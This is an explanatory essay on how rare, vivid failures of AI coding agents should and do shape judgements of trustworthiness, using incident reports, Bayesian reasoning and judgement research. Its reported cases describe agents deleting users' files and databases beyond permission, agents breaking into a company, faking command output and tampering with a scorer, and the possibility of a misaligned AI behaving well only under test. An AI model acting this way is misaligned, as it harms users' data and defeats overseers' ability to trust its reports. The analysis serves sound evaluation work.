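# How rare failures shape judgements of whether an AI system can be trusted

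## What an evaluator judges when shown a failure

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text in reply. Companies now build these models into products that take actions as well as answer questions. A coding assistant, for instance, opens files, runs commands and changes what is on a user's computer. These products run very large numbers of sessions, most of them uneventful. An evaluator is anyone who judges whether such a system should be relied on, such as a user, an auditor, the developer's own assessment team, a regulator or a journalist. Evaluators often see only a few of the sessions that went badly. How much those few should affect their judgement, and how much they do, are questions for probability theory, the psychology of judgement and the people who test the models.

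In a hypothetical case, a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program that will not build because the disk is full. Without permission, the assistant deletes an unrelated folder of the user's files, then completes the build and reports success. An evaluator reads the transcript, which contains the request, the commands, their output and the closing message.

Real cases come close to this one. In the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, product manager Anuraag Gupta describes how Google's coding assistant tried and failed to create a directory, then moved his files as if the directory existed, overwriting all but one of them.

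The evaluator has to judge how bad the act was, how often such acts happen, what disposition in the assistant produced it, and whether to rely on the assistant from now on. The transcript is good evidence of how bad the act was, but it provides almost no evidence of how often such acts happen. These judgements are easy to confuse, because a reader appalled by the loss of the folder will tend to feel that she has learned something about all four.

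### Harm and frequency

Severity is how much harm an act did or could have done. Deleting the only copy of a thesis is severe, but the same command from the same assistant wastes only a few minutes if the user made a backup an hour earlier. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents (models that call tools and act on the results) misusing their access to files. Among the reports where the outcome was known, 40% involved wholly or partly permanent losses, 29% involved damage that took real effort to repair, and 31% involved damage that was easy to repair.

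The words "could have done" matter too. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents ran without asking for approval and could reach live databases. Two of the agents issued commands to delete database tables. Both tables were scratch copies that the developer meant to rebuild, so no harm followed, but nothing in the arrangement would have told a scratch table from a critical one. An evaluator who scores only the damage would put this at zero. (It is an anonymised anecdote, and its telling makes no claim about how common such set-ups are.)

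A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities to fail, and it means little without knowing which situations were counted. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for coding agents, measures a simple one. It compares the files present before and after each run and marks the run if any original file is missing and nobody asked for its removal. The failure rate on those tasks is the number of marked runs divided by the total number of runs. The 290 public reports can't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the sessions in which no files were lost.

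Even with a proper denominator, a failure rate can vary widely with the situations tested. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents as offline tests and paired each with a control that lacked only the cause blamed in the report. Agents running on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with that cause present, and in at most 1% without it. Both are true failure rates for the same models, but neither is the rate in everyday use, which depends on how often the agent meets such hazards in everyday work. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise tests that reduce a tendency to one score, because the score changes with the mixture of situations in the test.

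A base rate is how common something is in the relevant population, before considering the case at hand. Zhong and colleagues traced 168 of their 290 reports at least partly to the model and 218 at least partly to the harness, the program that carries out the model's commands and should block dangerous ones. Many reports had both causes. For another public report of this kind, the base rate for the model having contributed is therefore about 58%. That figure would be a poor guide to a different population, such as every deletion in a company's logs.

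### What a disposition is

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain conditions. For example, an assistant might have a disposition to delete files outside the project whenever the disk is full. Researchers who test AI systems mostly call this a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally contrasts what a system tends to do with what it can do.

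Philosophers have worked on the idea for much longer, usually with glass as the example. A fragile glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing has the disposition to do M in condition C exactly when it would do M if C held. So the evaluator is partly asking what the assistant would have done in sessions that never took place, such as one where the disk had space or one where it had been told to ask first.

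Two well-known counterexamples to the simple analysis apply fairly directly to AI systems. If the fragile glass is wrapped in packing material, it will survive a blow, although most people would say it is still fragile. The packing masks its disposition to break. An assistant with the full-disk tendency might likewise run for months in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps it away from files outside the project, and leave only clean transcripts. The transcripts would also be clean if the disk never filled up.

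In the other counterexample, an object does something it has no disposition to do. A styrofoam dish does not normally break when struck, but suppose that someone who hates styrofoam is within earshot and tears the dish apart whenever he hears it struck. The dish then breaks when struck, even though it is not fragile.

Wang and colleagues' rebuild of a July 2025 incident has a somewhat similar structure. In the incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and the report blamed the use of the same database for development work and the live site. In the rebuild, the agent is asked to fix a bug, and running the project's tests, a normal step, wipes the live data. Current models lost the data in about half of the sessions. The data survived in all 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database. These results don't show a disposition to delete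 databases, but they are some evidence of carelessness, because a more careful agent would have checked what the tests touched. The rebuild also can't establish what happened inside Replit's own systems. The user there had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, so a tendency to override instructions is another possible explanation.

The hypothetical deletion can be read in just as many ways. Zhong and colleagues' collection includes an agent that deleted files when the user had asked it to archive them, and another that was supposed to remove only the files it had created but removed all the project's code. A third tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, which is what the command line takes that character to mean. In 28 reports, the harness dropped the user's instructions from the model's working text when it condensed a long session.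 The user loses files in every one of these cases, but each points to a different conditional tendency and so to different future failures. A better model might avoid misreading the request, but it could do little about an instruction missing from its working text.

Some philosophers reply that the packed glass has no disposition to break when struck, only a disposition to break when struck *without the packing*. An evaluator likewise has to decide whether she is judging the model alone or the model together with its sandbox. A user who will always run the assistant in a sandbox needs to know how the two behave together, while a developer about to put the same model into another product needs to know about the model by itself.

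A plain yes-or-no conditional fits a model badly because the model can act differently on two runs from the same starting point. A later account by the philosophers Manley and Wasserman fits better. On their account, a thing has a disposition if it would act that way in a suitable proportion of the cases where the condition holds, and context determines what is suitable. For the loss of irreplaceable files, that proportion could reasonably be very small. The standing objection is that nobody has a principled way to weight the cases, which include both near and far-fetched ones. An evaluator faces much the same difficulty when choosing a denominator for a failure rate.

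A system can also have too little of a tendency. An assistant that never deletes anything, for example, cannot clear out an old build. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model success on a task as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising as the tendency passes a lower limit and the other falling as it passes an upper limit. The system does well between the two limits, which differ from task to task.

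### From cues to reliance

Trustworthiness is how far a system actually behaves as the people relying on it need. Trust is a person's attitude towards the system. An assistant that never deletes files unasked is trustworthy in that respect, even if its user doesn't trust it with her documents because she has just read about a stranger's lost drive.

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), Schlicker, Baum and colleagues set out the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, an account of how people judge whether a system is trustworthy. They follow organisational psychology in treating trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, and they distinguish it from trusting behaviour, the act of relying. Someone may trust an assistant a good deal and still do a job herself because a mistake would be too serious. People can also rely on a system without trusting it much.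 The developers with the scratch tables, for example, had switched off approvals because the constant confirmations interrupted their work.

In the model, nobody observes a system's actual trustworthiness directly. Actual trustworthiness is how well the system matches what a particular person requires of it for a particular task. The same assistant may be trustworthy enough for a programmer with hourly backups but not for a photographer with one copy of her archive. People form a *perceived* trustworthiness from cues, such as a published accuracy figure, a company's logo, a colleague's remark or an error on the screen.

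How accurately a person perceives a system's trustworthiness depends on four things. The cue must be relevant, meaning that it varies with trustworthiness, and it must be available. The person must then detect it and utilise it properly, which means reading it correctly and giving it the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues adapted this scheme from psychological work on how people judge one another's personalities.

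The deletion transcript serves as a cue that the system is untrustworthy, and its vividness makes the cue more available and easier to detect. Somebody saved the transcript and passed it on, which people seldom do with a session in which nothing happened. It is also salient, meaning that it draws attention and stays in memory regardless of how often such cases occur. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection wrote "I am absolutely devastated" after the harm was done, and the line is hard to forget. Yet among the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent recognised the harm and apologised in only 21%, while in 68% it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong.

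On utilisation, Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which lay people gave more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale test results. But a vivid experience isn't more relevant because it is vivid. How much an evaluator can infer about the assistant from one deletion has to be calculated from how often such a deletion would occur under each disposition the assistant might have.

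In the model, primary cues, such as the transcript, come from the system itself. Secondary cues, such as a headline about the deletion, come from somebody else's assessment and reflect that person's standards. An assessment can also be justified but inaccurate, because an evaluator may correctly weigh every cue she has and still lack the one that mattered.

The model is more a psychological framework than a tested theory, and its originators leave how cues combine as an empirical question. Interviews about virtual doctors by Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues fit the model reasonably well. Participants' trust ranged from none to complete, and the researchers attributed this range partly to differences in people's standards and in how they found and used cues. Interviews cannot show how much any single cue mattered.

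### How failures reach an evaluator

Which failures are available as cues depends on the route by which they arrive, and every route leaves something out.

- An evaluator's own use filters out failures in kinds of work she never does, along with any she fails to notice. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 83% of affected users noticed the harm at once, 10% later and 8% not at all. The true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, since a user who has noticed nothing files no report.
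- News stories and incident catalogues filter out the uneventful sessions and most of the minor harm, and usually the mechanism as well. They also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed sources they could find and corrected 76, mostly for a number, a date or a model's name. Two more conflicted with their sources, among them a story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster's own investigation put down to human error. In OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), an entry in that intergovernmental body's incident monitor, the summary is itself AI-generated.
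- Testers who go looking for failures filter out ordinary situations, because they build the situations in which they expect something to go wrong. That is how Wang and colleagues could see in a few runs what a user might not meet in years.
- Scans of transcripts, in which a program or another model reads through the records of many sessions, filter out whatever their criteria do not describe. They can also let in acts that merely look bad, as the deletion of the two scratch tables would have. Their great advantage is that the uneventful sessions stay in the count.

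The same case may reach evaluators by more than one route. Gupta lost his files while using the assistant and posted an account on the software site GitHub, with what he presented as the full record of the session. That account became the source for the catalogue's entry. The entry includes the word "reportedly" and links to the record, so an evaluator who starts from the catalogue can still trace the case back to the commands.

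## What one rare failure should change in a careful evaluator's mind

A failure should change an evaluator's opinion of a system only to the extent that it was more likely under one hypothesis about the system than under another. The evaluator can calculate this change with Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. She assigns each hypothesis a probability before seeing the evidence (its prior), then estimates how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The rule combines these to give the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the evidence (its posterior).

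The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the probability of the one divided by the probability of the other, so 5% against 95% is 1 to 19. Write R for "the assistant is reckless", C for "the assistant is careful but sometimes confused", and E for the evidence. Then:

P(R given E) / P(C given E) = [P(R) / P(C)] × [P(E given R) / P(E given C)]

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

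The likelihood ratio measures how well the evidence distinguishes between two hypotheses. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however shocking the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that, for a medical test, the ratio for a positive result is the rate of positives among the sick divided by the rate among the healthy. It also points out that people with different priors can still agree on the likelihoods, so the two are worth arguing about separately.

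Priors are partly a matter of judgement, and it helps to state them before the evidence comes in. In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt stated a prior of about 25% that the first AIs able to make top human experts obsolete will be plotting against their creators. He then asked how much he should expect later evidence to change that estimate.

### One failure in a thousand tasks

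Suppose a reckless assistant wrongly deletes files once in 1,000 tasks, and a careful but sometimes confused one does so once in 100,000. Before testing an assistant, the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that it is the reckless kind. These numbers are invented, and real failure rates are hard to estimate.

She draws 1,000 tasks at random from everyday work and finds at least one bad deletion. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63.2%, if the assistant is reckless, and 1 − 0.99999^1,000, or just under 1%, if it is careful. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 63.5. Multiplying it by prior odds of 1 to 19 gives posterior odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a 77% probability that the assistant is reckless.

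That is a large change from one finding, but it leaves a 23% chance that the system is careful and she saw one of its rare failures. The result also depends heavily on the prior. An evaluator who started at 1% would end at 39%, and one who started at 20% at 94%.

If the 1,000 tasks had all gone well, her 5% would have fallen to 1.9%. Before looking, she should have given a failure a 4.1% chance and a clean result a 95.9% chance. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by those chances, is exactly 5%. This always holds, because anyone who expects to be more worried tomorrow, on average, ought to be more worried already. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that, as a result, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. By the same reasoning, an evaluator at 5% can give at most a 6.5%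 chance to ever reaching 77%. If she is certain to receive a transcript of a failure whatever the system is like, receiving it can't be a reason to raise her credence to 77%.

### How the search changes the evidence

Now suppose that testers ran a million tasks and report only that they found a bad deletion. A reckless assistant would have produced about 1,000 of them and a careful one about 10. The chance that a careful assistant would have produced none is less than 1 in 20,000. The testers were therefore almost sure to have a bad deletion to report either way, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the posterior stays at 5%, even if the transcript they attach is identical to the one from the thousand random tasks.

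| Tasks searched | Chance of at least one failure if reckless | Chance if careful | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for "reckless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% | 63.5 | 77% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 10.5 | 36% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% | 1.6 | 7.7% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 5.0% |

The evaluator's evidence is that somebody following a certain procedure reported a deletion, not just that the deletion happened. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely at the start. He flips it ten times and announces that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If he chose those three flips in advance, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. But if his rule was to announce every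 head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that it favours tails.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, treat the same problem formally, with the Monty Hall puzzle as one example. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Suppose the host must always open a door with a goat, never the contestant's own, and chooses at random if he has a choice. He would then open door 3 half the time if the prize were behind door 1 and every time if it were behind door 2. The likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of door 2, so she should switch. If she updates only on "the prize is not behind door 3", she will wrongly think doors 1 and 2 equally likely. Grünwald and Halpern's remedy is to assign probabilities to the protocol as well, meaning the rule by which the information arrived, though they admit that those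 probabilities aren't always clear.

An evaluator who doesn't know the protocol can still assign probabilities to the possibilities. Suppose she thinks the testers were equally likely to have run 1,000 tasks or a million, and would have reported a failure in either case. The probability of a report is then about 82% if the assistant is reckless and 50% if it is careful, so her posterior probability that it is reckless is about 8%. That is much closer to the 5% she would reach if she knew the search was large than to the 77% she would reach if she knew it was small, because a careful system's failures are nearly always found in large searches.

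The failures an evaluator hears about in the news are drawn from the whole population of users. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with a long list of crimes by cardiologists, then acknowledges having no reason to think cardiologists worse than any other profession. In a country of a billion people where one in a thousand is a robber, a writer could give a million true examples of robbers without showing anything unusual about the country. Someone who hears one story of police brutality a week likewise learns little about the police without knowing whether there are 100,000 officers or a million. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* makes the same point about coincidences. If a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a population of 250 million will have 250 of them daily. An assistant that handles ten million tasks a day and wrongly deletes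 something in one of every 100,000 would produce about 100 bad deletions a day.

Testers who build situations to provoke a failure need a slightly different calculation, because the failure rate in ordinary use no longer gives the likelihoods. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, instead uses the rates at which the testing procedure produces harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. If those rates are 90% and 10%, producing harm multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. If both are 90%, the result is no evidence either way. A developer or critic who publishes only the success rate against the model under test therefore hasn't given readers enough to interpret it. Kaur also warns that a hundred probes count as only one trial if an expert adapts each to the previous reply.

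### What the count restores

The testers with a million tasks could fix their report by stating how many failures they saw. A count near 1,000 would make it practically certain that the assistant is reckless, and a count near 10 that it is careful. With the two rates in the example, a failure rate above about one in 4,650 tasks favours "reckless", and a lower rate favours "careful".

A single failure can therefore be good news. If the testers ran 10,000 tasks and report "at least one" bad deletion, the probability that the assistant is reckless rises to 36%. If they report *exactly* one, it falls to about 0.03%, because a reckless assistant would have produced around ten. Kaur gives a milder example with 520 test prompts and candidate harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. Exactly one harmful reply favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. Developers rarely publish the numbers needed for such a calculation.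 In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact count and an exact denominator.

A minor failure can be reassuring when a motivated critic chose it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a short note on Gwern.net, treats arguments as data points of which the listener sees only a selection. It concludes that a weak argument against a belief can then rationally strengthen it. If someone determined to discredit the assistant could choose from a million transcripts and found only one lost folder of temporary files, the evaluator has learned that there was probably nothing much worse to find.

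Selection can strengthen evidence as well as weaken it. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, give the example of a treatment that the healthiest patients take. Good outcomes become more likely, but each is weaker evidence that the treatment works. They also show more generally that the highest values picked from a larger sample can be more or less informative than the same number of random values, depending on how the data are distributed. In the assistant's case, an evaluator with time for only one transcript would learn almost nothing from a random one, which would very probably be clean under either hypothesis. She would learn a great deal from the worst of 5,000, provided she knew it had been selected that way, because it would contain a bad deletion 99% of the time if the assistant were reckless and 5% of the time if it were careful. Yudkowsky warns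 against using "that evidence was filtered" as an excuse to ignore whatever one dislikes.

### Severity in belief and in decision

The argument so far has not depended on the value of the lost files. Suppose that one bad deletion in ten destroys something irreplaceable, whether or not the assistant is reckless. Learning that this deletion destroyed something irreplaceable, such as a finished thesis, then multiplies both likelihoods by one-tenth and leaves their ratio unchanged. The loss is more serious, but the assistant is no more likely to be reckless.

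Severity does change the decision, because the average cost of failures per task is the failure rate times the average loss per failure. At one failure in 100,000 tasks, a loss of $10,000 per failure averages 10 cents a task, and a loss of $10 million averages $100.

Say the assistant saves its user $5 of work on each task. If a bad deletion would cost her $10,000, then at her prior of 5% for "reckless" she should expect to lose about 60 cents a task, and the assistant is worth using. At 77% she should expect to lose about $7.70, and it isn't. Here the failure changes her decision by changing her belief. If a bad deletion would cost $10 million, she shouldn't let the assistant near those files even if she is *certain* that it is careful, because she would be paying $100 to save $5. In that case the dispute over its disposition makes no difference to what she should do. (Averages also understate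 the problem for a firm that a single $10 million loss would bankrupt.)

Kaur also treats severity as setting the threshold for action. If wrongly deploying an unsafe model is L times as bad as a needless delay, a regulator should deploy only when the odds that the model is unsafe are below 1 to L. In the file-deletion example, the evaluator would need roughly 1,700 clean random tasks before going ahead if L is 100, and about 6,300 if L is 10,000. Raising the stakes increases the number of clean runs she needs but doesn't change how much evidence each one provides.

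The exception is an act so severe that only one of the dispositions would be likely to produce it. Suppose that one in ten of a reckless assistant's bad deletions wipes a whole drive, while a careful assistant nearly always checks before so sweeping a command, so that only one in 1,000 of its bad deletions does the same. The severity multiplies the odds that the assistant is reckless by a further 100. Such an act can remain strong evidence even when it turns up in a very large search. In a million tasks, a reckless assistant would wipe about 100 drives, and a careful one would have only a 1% chance of wiping any. If testers report finding a wiped drive in a million tasks, the posterior probability that the assistant is reckless is about 84%, whereas a report of an ordinary deletion would have left it at 5%. An evaluator would be seriously mistaken to dismiss the wiped drive because the testers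 had looked at a million transcripts.

The severity of a failure is evidence of how careful a system is only when it depends on something the system could take into account. Whether the user had a backup usually doesn't count, because the assistant had no way of knowing. Even a wiped drive may have an innocent cause, such as the slip with the file named "~" in Zhong and colleagues' collection. If a careful assistant is as likely to make that slip as a reckless one, the size of the loss doesn't help an evaluator tell which kind of assistant made it.

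### When one case is enough

A single confirmed failure proves that such a failure can happen. The hypothesis "this assistant never deletes files outside the project" assigns zero probability to any such deletion, so one confirmed case eliminates it, whatever its prior probability and however long the search took. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) compares this with the same case's effect on predictions. If every failure rate was initially equally likely, and a system then succeeds in all but one of n trials, the probability that it succeeds next time is n/(n + 2). For 999 successes and one failure, that is 99.8%, compared with 99.9% for 1,000 successes and no failures.

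The importance of proving that a failure is possible depends on what the evaluator was relying on. If a hospital installed an assistant because its sandbox made outside deletions impossible, one confirmed outside deletion removes the reason for installing it. But a programmer who gave an assistant permission to delete files already knew it could delete the wrong ones, so her open question is how often it will. Kaur therefore separates whether a failure can happen from how often it happens, and calls it invalid to compare the strength of a reproduced failure as proof of capability with the strength of a clean test as evidence about rates. The failure also has to be genuine. As evidence of capability, a reported failure has a likelihood ratio of one divided by the chance of a false finding, such as the story about the lost season of Swedish television.

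### Concealment and missing hypotheses

Sometimes the most informative part of a transcript comes after the harm. If the assistant deletes the folder and then edits the log to remove the command, the edit may be far stronger evidence against it than the deletion. Confusion can easily explain a wrong path in a delete command, but it doesn't explain a doctored log well. A cheerful closing message is much weaker evidence. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, most agents whose reaction is known carried on, so an evaluator should expect silence from trustworthy and untrustworthy assistants alike.

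An evaluator who finds that an AI system concealed something still has to work out why. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI studying what the agents did. In more than 7% of the transcripts, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), agents had deliberately faked a command's output. Yet they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Much of the hiding was aimed at an automatic scorer, which the agents mistakenly believed would fail them if it saw that they had cheated. Hiding cheating from a scorer is still serious misconduct, but it is evidence for a different disposition from a wish to mislead the developers.

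The same incident shows how an evaluator's list of hypotheses can leave out the right one. The Decoder's early account, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, followed OpenAI in describing a break-in to steal solutions to the tasks. Some agents did give that reason, but the most common reason in the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning text they wrote before acting, was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. An evaluator weighing "theft of answers" against "accident" would have found strong evidence for theft and missed the main motive.

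Bayes' rule offers partial protection here. In an example from Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, three suspects share 92% of the probability, and the relative odds among them come out right however the remaining 8% is divided among everyone else. The absolute probabilities, however, do depend on how it is divided. Suppose the evaluator of the coding assistant had reserved 1% for a fault in the harness that drops the user's instructions and causes a bad deletion once in 100 tasks. After at least one failure in 1,000 random tasks, the odds of "reckless" against "careful" are still 3.3 to 1, but the probability of "reckless" is 62% instead of 77%, and that of the harness fault has risen from 1% to 20%.

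An evaluator can learn from a count of failures that her list of hypotheses is incomplete. Suppose she expects 1,000 bad deletions in a million tasks if the system is "reckless" and 10 if it is "careful", and the testers find 215. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses would be close to 1, and if she looked only at the ratio, she would conclude that she had learned nothing. But 215 is extremely improbable under both hypotheses, so she should conclude that neither fits and that the rate is about one in 4,650.

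No number of clean tests will reveal a system that behaves well because it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a naive argument for safety that starts with even odds that an AI is misaligned and assumes that a misaligned one would misbehave on 1% of inputs. After about a thousand clean tests, the odds of misalignment fall below 1 in 20,000. The calculation is sound, but it assumes that the AI's behaviour is fixed. A misaligned AI that could recognise the tests and behave well throughout them would be as certain to pass as an aligned one, so the likelihood ratio between the two would be 1 after any number of tests.

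### Copies of one model

Copies of a model have the same learned parameters, so a failure by one copy is evidence about all of them, including those that have not failed so far. By contrast, an evaluator can infer little about an employee from a coworker's mistake.

Two agents' failures can overlap heavily. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures. Choosing that model from another vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

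This matters to a user who hopes to make the coding assistant safe by having a second copy check its commands. If each copy misses a bad deletion once in 1,000 tasks and their failures are independent, both will miss one only once in a million. With the 90% overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would miss one about once in 1,060 tasks, and the second copy would be almost useless. (Their same-model pairs used one fairly small model on artificial missions, so the figure may not carry over to larger models or to file deletions.)

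Shared parameters are only part of the explanation. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that copies of language models interpreting a teammate's play in the card game Hanabi were wrong together far more often than they would be if their errors were independent. Most of the excess came from shared difficulty. A statistical model given only how hard each teammate was to read and how accurate each language model was already predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. A different model may therefore fail on the same hard cases.

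An evaluator should also give correlated failures less weight than independent ones. Two bad deletions in two randomly drawn tasks would each multiply the odds of "reckless" by 100, for a combined factor of 10,000. If the second came from running the first task again, it would add very little, because a task that confused a careful assistant once would probably confuse it again. In the Hugging Face incident, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. They were mostly copies of one model, and they were encouraging and instructing one another on a shared message board, so their decisions were far from 700 independent observations of the model's tendencies. The copies also did not all act alike. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, a reader quotes a passage describing an agent that worked out what another was doing, judged it malicious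 and refused to take part.

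## How people weigh rare and vivid cases

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have compared people's intuitive judgements with the answers that Bayes' rule or simple counting would give. Their subjects judged students, taxis and gambles, but these tasks had much in common with evaluating an AI system. People tend to give too much weight to a description of one case and too little to figures for the whole population. They also tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. They can give rare events either too much or too little weight, depending partly on whether they read about the risk or learned it from experience.

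### Base-rate neglect

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky told 171 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 engineers and lawyers. One group heard that 30 of the men were engineers and 70 were lawyers, and the other group heard the reverse. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, who took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

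The second group's odds that a description belonged to an engineer should have been 5.44 times the first group's, however informative the description was, because (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44. If the first group was right to give a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, the second should have given him 84%. The average estimates were 50% in the first group and 55% in the second.

When the subjects knew nothing about a man, they used the base rate correctly, and the two groups put the chance that he was an engineer at 30% and 70%. They did worse when they were given an uninformative description. "Dick" was a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. Nothing in that description bears on whether he is an engineer, so the right answers were still 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%.

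People also relied on evidence they distrusted. In another experiment, 114 psychology graduate students read a sketch of "Tom W.", a tidy, unsociable student with a taste for science fiction. The sketch supposedly came from personality tests taken in high school, and the graduate students thought such tests would identify the right field only 23% of the time. They then ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% put computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge probability by "representativeness", meaning how closely a case resembles their picture of a category.

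A problem about a taxi shows the error with simpler numbers. In the version analysed by Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. The court finds that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The odds that the cab was Green are therefore:

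(15/85) × (80/20) = 12/17

If the witness says the cab was Green, the probability that it was Green is 12/29, or 41%. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 Green ones Green, but would also call 17 of the 85 Blue ones Green, making 29 in total.

When Bar-Hillel gave the problem to 52 people, their median answer was 80%, the witness's accuracy. Only about 10% gave an answer close to 41%. Other researchers found the same median, and it still matched the witness's accuracy when they changed the order of the facts, the colours or the numbers. Lyon and Slovic gave their subjects written arguments for using both figures or only one of them, and half chose the argument that only the witness mattered.

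An evaluator who made this mistake with the coding assistant would ignore her 5% prior that it is reckless. After seeing at least one bad deletion in 1,000 random tasks, she would treat the likelihood ratio of 63.5 as the odds that the assistant is reckless and conclude that the probability is 98%, when it should be 77%.

Professional training only partly protects people from ignoring base rates. Simply Psychology's *Base Rate Fallacy*, a review for students, describes a 1978 study at Harvard Medical School in which Casscells and colleagues asked physicians, students and staff how likely it was that someone who tested positive for a disease had it. The disease affects one person in 1,000, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 50 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill, so a positive result means about a 2% chance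 of disease. Only about 18% of the sample gave roughly that answer, while 45% answered 95%.

### When people do use base rates

Bar-Hillel's explanation is that people rank information by how relevant it seems, then rely on the more relevant item and neglect the rest. A city's mix of cabs seems to have nothing to do with a specific accident. She tested the idea with a problem that had the same numbers but a different story. A pumping station has two motors, one of which has caused 85% of past breakdowns and the other 15%. After a new breakdown, a device that is right four times in five identifies the second motor as the cause. Here the base rate seems relevant because it suggests that one motor is in worse condition. The median estimate among 39 people was a 40% chance that the second motor was at fault, close to the correct answer of 41%.

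This evidence is more mixed than that one result suggests. Bar-Hillel used seven such problems, all intended to make the two figures seem equally relevant, and the median answers ranged from 38% to 75%. In her journal version, *The base-rate fallacy in probability judgments* (1980), she says that people will combine the two kinds of information when they see them as equally relevant, but her experiments don't show how to predict when people will see them that way.

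A later experiment by Krynski and Tenenbaum, which Simply Psychology also describes, suggests a practical way to help. They asked people how likely cancer was after a positive mammogram, and correct answers rose from 8% to 46% when they added that harmless cysts could also cause a positive result. For the coding assistant, the equivalent would be to explain that a careful model can also delete the wrong files if the harness has dropped the user's instructions. This gives the evaluator a reason to expect some bad deletions from careful assistants, and may make it easier to take their number into account.

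The psychologists Gigerenzer and Hoffrage objected to the format of the classic problems. They argued that people are adapted to learning from cases they meet one at a time, so they reason better with natural frequencies (plain counts such as "10 out of 100 people") than with percentages. In this format, the assistant problem would begin with 1,000 assistants, 50 of them reckless and 950 careful. If testers run each on 1,000 random tasks, about 32 of the reckless ones and 9 of the careful ones will make at least one bad deletion. Readers can then see fairly easily that roughly three-quarters of the assistants with a bad deletion are reckless.

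Counts help, but far less than the early experiments suggested. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reported improvements from under 20% correct to around 50% or more in some studies. McDowell and Jacobs combined 226 estimates from 35 published studies in a 2017 meta-analysis and found a rise from about 4% to about 24%, according to Simply Psychology. Base-rate neglect therefore depends partly on how researchers word their problems, but about three-quarters of people still answer incorrectly when given counts.

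### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

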